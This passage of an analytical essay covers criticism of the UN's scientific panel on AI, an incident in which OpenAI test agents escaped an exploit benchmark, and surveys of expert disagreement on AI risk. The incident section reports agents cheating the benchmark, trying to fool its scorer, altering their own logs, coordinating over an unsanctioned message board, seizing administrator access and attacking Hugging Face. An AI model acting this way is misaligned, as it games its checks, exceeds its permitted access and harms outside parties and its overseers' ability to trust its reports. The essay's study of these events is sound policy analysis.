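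Oweke is also concerned that four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. That share is small compared with the EU's expert group, where half the members came from industry. But readers would still want to know which sections those four members wrote, since the panel is assessing their employers.

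Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel smoothed over disagreement, and the panel's treatment of employment supports this. They further object that it relied on evidence from developers after warning that developers design their own safety tests. One of their weaker examples is the estimate of how fast agents' abilities are doubling, which comes from METR. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. A stronger example is the benchmark FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The panel reports that scores on it rose from 19% to 88% in little more than a year, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems.

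The security blogger flyingpenguin found a clearer case. According to *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, the panel's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model rest on three documents: two from Anthropic and one by a participant in Anthropic's security programme. The panel may have had no better source for a model that few outsiders could test, but it could have named the sources of this evidence in the text as well as in the references.

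The complaint about emphasis is harder to assess. Tucker and colleagues think the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covers the everyday harms of existing systems thinly, reflecting the research interests of prominent members. Of the report's eight main findings, three concern frontier models or agents. The other five cover languages, countries' capacity, the conditions for useful AI, disinformation and human rights. The contents are therefore fairly balanced, unlike the publicity. The panel's web page for the report, which a minister's office is more likely to read than the chapter on children's rights, gives the "central warning" as safeguards failing to keep pace with capabilities.

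Finally, they argue that the panel's description of existing rules as inadequate risks pushing governments towards reckless action. They cite an American export-control directive that forced Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. The directive came before the report, so it is not evidence of the report's effects.

### What the UN has said in reply

The UN had already addressed some of these concerns in its FAQ, which says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. These assurances answer the worry about interference by states and officials reasonably well. The FAQ also says that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. This does not meet the request to publish disclosures, because a disclosure that only the UN can read does not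 help outsiders decide whom to trust.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the British outlet investigated the panel's links with donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links are hard to avoid because so much of the field's money comes from technology fortunes. This is a good reason to publish them, since general suspicion does the most harm to members who have nothing to hide.

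Another criticism concerns the panel's suggestion that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" poorer countries pool money and computing power. An article in Tech Policy Press objects that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The panel had made nearly the same point, warning that such countries may gain access to AI "while losing practical control". The panel has no power to design the fund, so the objection is better directed at the governments that will.

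### The break-in at Hugging Face

While diplomats were preparing for the July launch, agents at OpenAI escaped from a test. In 2026 the company was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. An agent passes an exercise by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a practice system. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI used an internal research prototype and a model called GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave them fewer safeguards than its products have and, in some runs, far more room to reason. ExploitGym's developers suspected that a few of the tasks were impossible.

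The table combines Forlini's account with a reconstruction by Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*.

| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | a team saw an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access | let the work continue |
| 27 June | an alert about network scanning led researchers to Artifactory, a file-sharing tool that agents were using as a message board | advised that there was no need to stop the run |
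| 5 July | another alert showed that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | made partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets | did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | a further alert pointed to unusual activity | traced the attack to its own models and said so publicly |
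| 23–29 July | one copy of a model was still running on the last day | shut the research models down in stages |

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was behind it. The consequences were limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more damage.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, to investigate. Three researchers spent six days at the company and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, had sent about 70,000 messages and files over the board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

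The investigators found that the agents already had the answers, although many news stories had described the attack as an attempt to steal them. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had developed a way of cheating on any ExploitGym task within four hours. Their remaining problem was that the automated scorer might notice they had not solved the exercises properly. Agents spent days trying to fool it, and tried to alter the logs of their own actions. One found login credentials for Hugging Face and designed a malicious dataset that made the site's server return unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of others were using the same trick. In their written reasoning, they most often said they were doing so to learn how the scorer worked.

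Apart from the redactions the investigators noted in their text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But it limited their examination to 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings of May and June. The investigators also did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the compromise went, or how well the company had handled it. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found these limits more frightening than the details of the attack. OpenAI's own report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, so outsiders cannot check whether the wording encouraged cheating. The best independent evidence is therefore about the agents' behaviour, while information about the managers' decisions comes mostly from the company's own account.

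### Misaligned agents or careless managers

The panel published its interpretation in its first thematic brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief fits Haas's description of experts telling governments what happened and why after a shock. In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio explained that loss of control needs a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that in that summer "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory".

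On this account, the goal came from training, where the models had learned to earn rewards in ways nobody intended, like the boat in OpenAI's racing game. More capable models find more loopholes and are better at hiding that they used them. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, stopping these agents therefore does not prove that people will stay in control of stronger ones. The panel does not estimate how likely a worse outcome is or when it might happen.

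The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report had already listed the three conditions in almost the same words, so they did not come from studying the incident. Having a theory before the event can be a strength, because the theory made a prediction of sorts, but it can also lead its holders to notice what fits. The panel also defines loss of control more loosely than Bengio's other report, which applies the term only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The incident does not meet that stricter definition, because OpenAI did stop its agents. The panel requires only that people cannot reliably constrain a system, and OpenAI arguably could not constrain its agents for weeks.

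Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, rejected this reading two weeks later. They argue that the system worked as its makers had built it, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and does not enforce the rules. They say the panel presented a company's failure as a technical mystery and said too little about holding the company accountable. They also object to saying, for example, that agents "willingly took the risk" for the group's benefit, because a model's written reasoning is only plausible text and not evidence of a motive.

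Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the dates, noting that OpenAI had several chances to stop over 64 days and had deliberately loosened its rules for some of the work. They see no evidence that the agents could not be controlled, and warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence. OpenAI's own explanation illustrates this concern. The company first treated the break-in as a security problem, but its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later attributed the break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This explanation agrees with the panel's account but only weakly confirms it, because it is also convenient for OpenAI.

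The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Tucker and colleagues describe agents taking harmful shortcuts towards a fixed goal, which is close to a definition of misalignment. The panel's press release says the "immediate lesson" is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and the brief says the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices". Misalignment and poor security were probably both necessary, because a properly isolated network would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, and agents that did not try to cheat would have had no reason to go there.

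The objection to reading motives into text is partly right, because the investigators' finding about why the agents attacked depends on what the agents wrote. But the agents also altered logs and uploaded a malicious dataset, and a company would need to prevent those actions whatever was going on inside the model. VUB, a university in Brussels, reports a similar warning from one of its professors, Ann Dooms, after a podcaster described the agents as a series of "AI civilisations". One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last, so the people who gathered the evidence were not neutral about its meaning either.

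The two readings lead to different remedies. If the main cause was poor management, existing law may be enough, and fines would lead companies to isolate their tests. If the main cause was the way developers train models, better isolation only delays further incidents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers take the second view and expect similar incidents even with better security. The panel declined to choose a remedy. It described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle accidents, with incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection, all of which would help on either reading.

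American authorities have so far acted mainly on the managerial reading. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries into OpenAI, and in November California sued the company, arguing that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Existing laws let them do this before scientists had settled why the agents cheated.

### Geneva, and what governments did next

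The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as its scientific starting point. Delegates had five days to read the report. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page offers the full text in English and French but only the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, even though the panel criticises AI developers for neglecting most of the world's languages.

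The Dialogue brings together all member states, along with companies, academics and civil society. Governments designed it without the power to regulate or enforce anything, so the panel's findings could not have led directly to a binding decision in Geneva. In February, Euronews (2026) quoted Guterres as saying that the panel would let all countries "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. Delegates from the 118 countries could now question the evidence in the same room as the Americans and the Chinese, using the same document, but their ministries would still be unable to test a model.

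The panel has more access than most expert networks in this field. Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September, two days after the brief came out. The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, although Guterres told reporters that weaponisation was a major concern and that the panel should clarify how such technologies are being used.

Despite the panel's access, no decision has yet clearly come from its work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel through which the United States and China agreed to alert each other to AI incidents on 20 September, the day before the panel published its brief. The channel is consistent with the brief, which stressed that failures can cross borders and that no country sees enough of them alone, but the proposal came first. The British prime minister's call for human control, disclosure of incidents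 and independent checks came after the brief, in November. However, AI safety researchers had recommended such measures for years, and anyone might have reached the same conclusions from newspaper reports in July.

Five months is a short time to look for signs of the panel's influence, and it has so far published only a preliminary report and an unedited brief. Its first comprehensive report will go to the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Governments can use the Assembly's high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, later that year, to decide whether the panel needs published rules, public declarations of interest or its own secretariat.

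## How far AI experts agree about risk

The UN panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement among experts, which is hard without knowing how much they disagree. Researchers have tried to measure this with surveys and forecasting studies. The extent of disagreement matters for every network that advises governments on AI, because an epistemic community needs shared causal beliefs. If AI experts hold incompatible causal beliefs, nobody can speak for them as a whole.

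### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest survey in 2023. It emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those it reached. One question was how likely future AI advances were to end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

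The wording affected the answers. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, the median was higher, at 10%. An outcome cannot be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so mentioning control probably made disaster easier to imagine. Who answers matters even more. When the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience a similar question before it began, the mean was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are an extreme case of self-selection, but the AI Impacts survey also depended on who chose to respond, and nobody knows how the 85% of researchers who did not respond would have answered.

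The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in 2022 to try to get more careful answers. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes 169 forecasters who spent four months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. Roughly half were experts on particular dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in earlier contests about world politics. The superforecasters thought extinction from AI much less likely than the AI experts did. Their record comes from questions that were settled fairly quickly, so it may not carry over to forecasts about 2100. The experts were not a neutral sample either, since 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

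The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of more than 300 computer scientists, company staff, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked them in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered once assuming that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and once assuming that by then it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

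In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk, each rating only the subjects they knew. Among people whose invitations the team could track, 20% took part. The table gives results from all four studies.

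| Study | What counted as the disaster | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | no date | median 5% |
| Tournament, 2022 | extinction caused by AI | 2100 | medians of 3% (AI experts) and 0.4% (superforecasters) |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | experts' median 2% |
| The same panel, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | experts' median 10% |
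| The same panel, no scenario given | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | experts' median 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues | dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or comparable harm to society | 2030 | mean 21.5% |

A newspaper could present any of these figures as the chance of an AI catastrophe. The last one looks more alarming than the others, but $100 billion is a much lower threshold than the deaths of some 800 million people, and a mean gives more weight to the most worried respondents. The Delphi experts were still worried. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years, and every one of them at least 5% even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions, so two experts who gave the same number may have been imagining different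 policies.

The Delphi experts agreed more about who should act than about what will go wrong. For most risks, they reached consensus that developers of general-purpose AI bear high responsibility, and they rated governments and regulators similarly. But when each expert picked three main concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Their estimates differed most on how likely the worst outcomes were.

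The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters on its standing panel also disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to kill as many as 10% of humanity. Some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe reached that scale. A high estimate of risk can also coexist with optimism about AI's overall effects. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

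Such forecasts also go out of date quickly. In that survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. All of these studies took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

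### Tools or agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) examined why experts differ on "P(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied.

Field found two clusters of belief among respondents. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Of all respondents, 35% agreed that people will always be able to switch off a misbehaving system, and 51% agreed that AI will develop a drive to preserve itself.

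A broader question concealed this split. When asked whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 77% of respondents said yes. But 43% said that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Campaigners and lobbyists could therefore quote the survey accurately in support of opposing positions.

Field suspects that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that power is useful for almost any goal) fairly well or better. Another term, "scalable oversight", refers to the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew it, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

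The evidence for this explanation is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought the risks were overstated. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find an argument unconvincing have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Field also had participants read a short passage, which in most cases was a warning about advanced technology, but their opinions hardly changed.

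### Eight weeks of argument

A longer experiment makes ignorance look even less likely to be the main cause of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a structured debate in April and May 2023 between 22 people the organisers chose because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

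| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said that even these small changes had little to do with the arguments. By the end, each group could summarise the other's case well, so they had not simply misunderstood each other.

Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and thought that killing everyone would remain difficult. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals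 after humans arrived. When the organisers extended the period to a thousand years and included other severe outcomes, such as a collapse in well-being, the median probabilities were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

The groups also had different standards of evidence. Sceptics distrusted arguments with many logical steps but said they would respond to demonstrations. One of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar group would, by 2030, find a model able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if such a model were found, and concerned participants would be reassured if it were not. Even so, the institute expected the answer to one of the best such questions to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points. The Hugging Face break-in is close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics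 wanted, though those agents were trying to cheat on a test and OpenAI did shut them down.

Another question was whether participants' own peers would persuade them to change their minds. Learning from colleagues is sensible, but it makes a thousand signatures from one community weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

### An average that nobody believes

The debate shows how misleading a single figure for expert opinion can be. The table uses the simplifying assumption that every participant held their group's final median. It shows what a survey would report with the actual participants and with one more.

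| Panel | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 11 sceptics and 11 concerned | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 12 sceptics and 11 concerned | 9.6% | 0.12% |
| 11 sceptics and 12 concerned | 10.5% | 20% |

If half of an expert panel thinks the risk is 0.12% (about one in 800) and the other half thinks it is 20%, the average is about 10%, which nobody on the panel believes. A minister who heard only the average might decide on moderate precautions, though the lower estimate would hardly justify a new regulator and the higher one would justify an emergency response. The median is no more reliable, because adding one expert can move it from 10.1% to either 0.12% or 20%.

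In surveys, many AI researchers hold views between the extremes. The AI Impacts results show that opinion is lopsided, but not that it splits into two camps. Readers can tell these patterns apart if a survey publishes the whole distribution as well as the average.

### Disagreement about causes

In *Why They Disagree* (2025, since revised), Koçak, Puranam and Truong traced disagreements to the premises behind them. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI between 2018 and 2026, compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and sort the underlying disagreements by type. About 40% concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and only 11% values.

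One example is the disagreement between Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with well-behaved AI systems protecting people from harmful ones. Yampolskiy considers it impossible to guarantee control of a superintelligent system, and thinks one failure might be enough because nobody could recover from it. Values played a larger part when guests discussed AI companions, where they disagreed partly about what counts as a real relationship.

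Podcast guests are an unrepresentative sample of experts, and hosts like people with strong opinions. Language models did the sorting, although two people checked the arguments extracted for 30 of the speakers. But in the structured debate, which used a completely different method, people also disagreed mainly about how the world works. That kind of disagreement is harder to reconcile with the idea of a single epistemic community. Nearly all the experts want to avoid catastrophe, but they don't share the causal beliefs a government would need to decide what to do about it.

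### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the two Princeton sceptics who have worked on Bengio's report, developed the best-known rival causal account in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Such a technology can transform society, but people take decades to put it to use and remain in control of it.

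Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating the invention of a method from its use. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model still has to test it, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, however good the model is. They also distinguish intelligence from power. A system can do great damage only if it has access to important things, and they expect organisations to withhold that access until the system has proved reliable in smaller jobs. A model that badly misunderstood its instructions would usually fail in those smaller jobs first.

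They therefore propose different remedies. They worry more about accidents, misuse, inequality and concentrated power than about machines escaping control, and would put many defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email filter can check the links in the message. They want societies to become more resilient and oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved developers, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

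They also doubt that surveys of extinction risk are useful. In 2024 they argued that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, since there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. The structured debate partly supports them, because after eight weeks of work its careful participants still gave estimates more than a hundredfold apart.

The best reply to their account is that the constraints they describe mainly slow customers. A developer can use a new model for its own research as soon as it is trained, without having to persuade a hospital or regulator. Competition also gives companies a reason to trust systems before they have proved trustworthy. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a company tool without anyone at the company having decided that they were reliable enough to have it.

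Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that ordinary isolation of the test would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. That reply holds as long as people can notice and repair failures. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether people could still do so with much more capable systems, and experiments on today's models cannot settle the question.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

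Governments may not have to settle experts' disagreements about AI risk before they act. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement from constitutional law. The parties to such an agreement accept the same measure for different reasons, without settling their disagreement about those reasons. Stix and Maas recommend this approach when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. Their examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, whose drafters came from religious and political traditions that could not have agreed on where rights come from.

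A duty to report serious AI incidents could work the same way. A safety researcher wants reports because small escapes may be early signs of larger ones, and a researcher on discrimination wants them because victims need evidence. Someone who considers AI a normal technology can support them because investigating crashes made aviation safer.

Two of the most opposed groups have already found some agreement. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and humans may lose control within a few years. The two sides still disagreed about how fast AI would develop, but both supported more transparency and auditing, wanted governments to be able to follow what developers were doing, and thought AI should not yet control critical systems.

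Charlotte Stix coordinated the EU's High-Level Expert Group while writing the paper with Matthijs Maas, so she had seen a divided group of experts try to draft a common text. She and Maas warn that policymakers may treat a field whose experts quarrel as a collection of interest groups. They give the example of nanotechnology, where a public dispute between two scientists in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature and, in their view, deprived it of a chance to influence policy.

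Experts who support the same policy for different reasons tend to disagree when somebody has to write the details. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report incidents connected with catastrophic risks. That suits a safety researcher, but it would not cover a biased algorithm that falsely accuses people of benefit fraud. Experts may also disagree about how to respond to a report. After an AI agent escapes from a test, one side may want to stop training and the other to fix the network.

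How much experts need to agree before governments adopt a measure depends largely on how burdensome it is. Incident reports take little effort and are useful under almost any theory of AI risk. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period between generations of models would be a much heavier burden, and it makes little sense to anyone who does not believe that AI could soon speed up its own development dangerously. Governments are unlikely to impose such a delay based on an expert agreement that avoids that question.

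### Organising a consensus

Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that researchers should try to settle more of these questions themselves. Universities and companies produce evidence and Bengio's report summarises it, but he found no established process for forming a consensus about it. He thinks the AI summits are too political for this and proposes NeurIPS instead, which had more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024 and has a reputation that might persuade governments to listen.

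Bommasani wants the conference to learn from the IPCC, which reaches conclusions by discussion instead of voting and uses fixed terms for degrees of confidence. He does not expect AI researchers to agree on everything. The structured debate suggests starting with narrow questions, such as whether a particular test reliably detects deception, because its 22 participants could not agree about extinction in two months and a conference is unlikely to do better. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which has an interest in the answers. Bommasani believes the conference can manage this with rules on conflicts of interest, as it already does when reviewing papers.

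A larger difficulty is that many of the disputed causal beliefs fall outside computer science. For example, predicting whether a hospital will adopt a model too early requires knowledge of hospitals. The United Nations University policy brief *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) recommends including social scientists, companies and people with local knowledge. That would give a fuller picture of the risks but probably make agreement harder to reach.

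The brief relies more on consensus than Stix and Maas do. It says that scientists do not yet agree on what AI is or what effects it could have, and that until they do, policies will keep being scrapped and rewritten. It supports the UN's decision to create a panel that assesses evidence without recommending policy. Lucia Velasco works for the UN office that coordinates the panel's secretariat, so the brief is partly an institution's explanation of its own design. But there are good precedents for separating assessment from policy. A UN committee has assessed the effects of radiation since 1955 and left safety standards to other bodies, which have used its findings for decades.

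Velasco and colleagues also describe a case in which consensus among experts failed to persuade some governments. Between 2005 and 2008, more than 400 experts took part in an international assessment of farming. Their reports criticised industrial agriculture and favoured methods that work with local ecosystems. The United States, Canada and Australia, all large exporters of farm products, rejected the final assessment.
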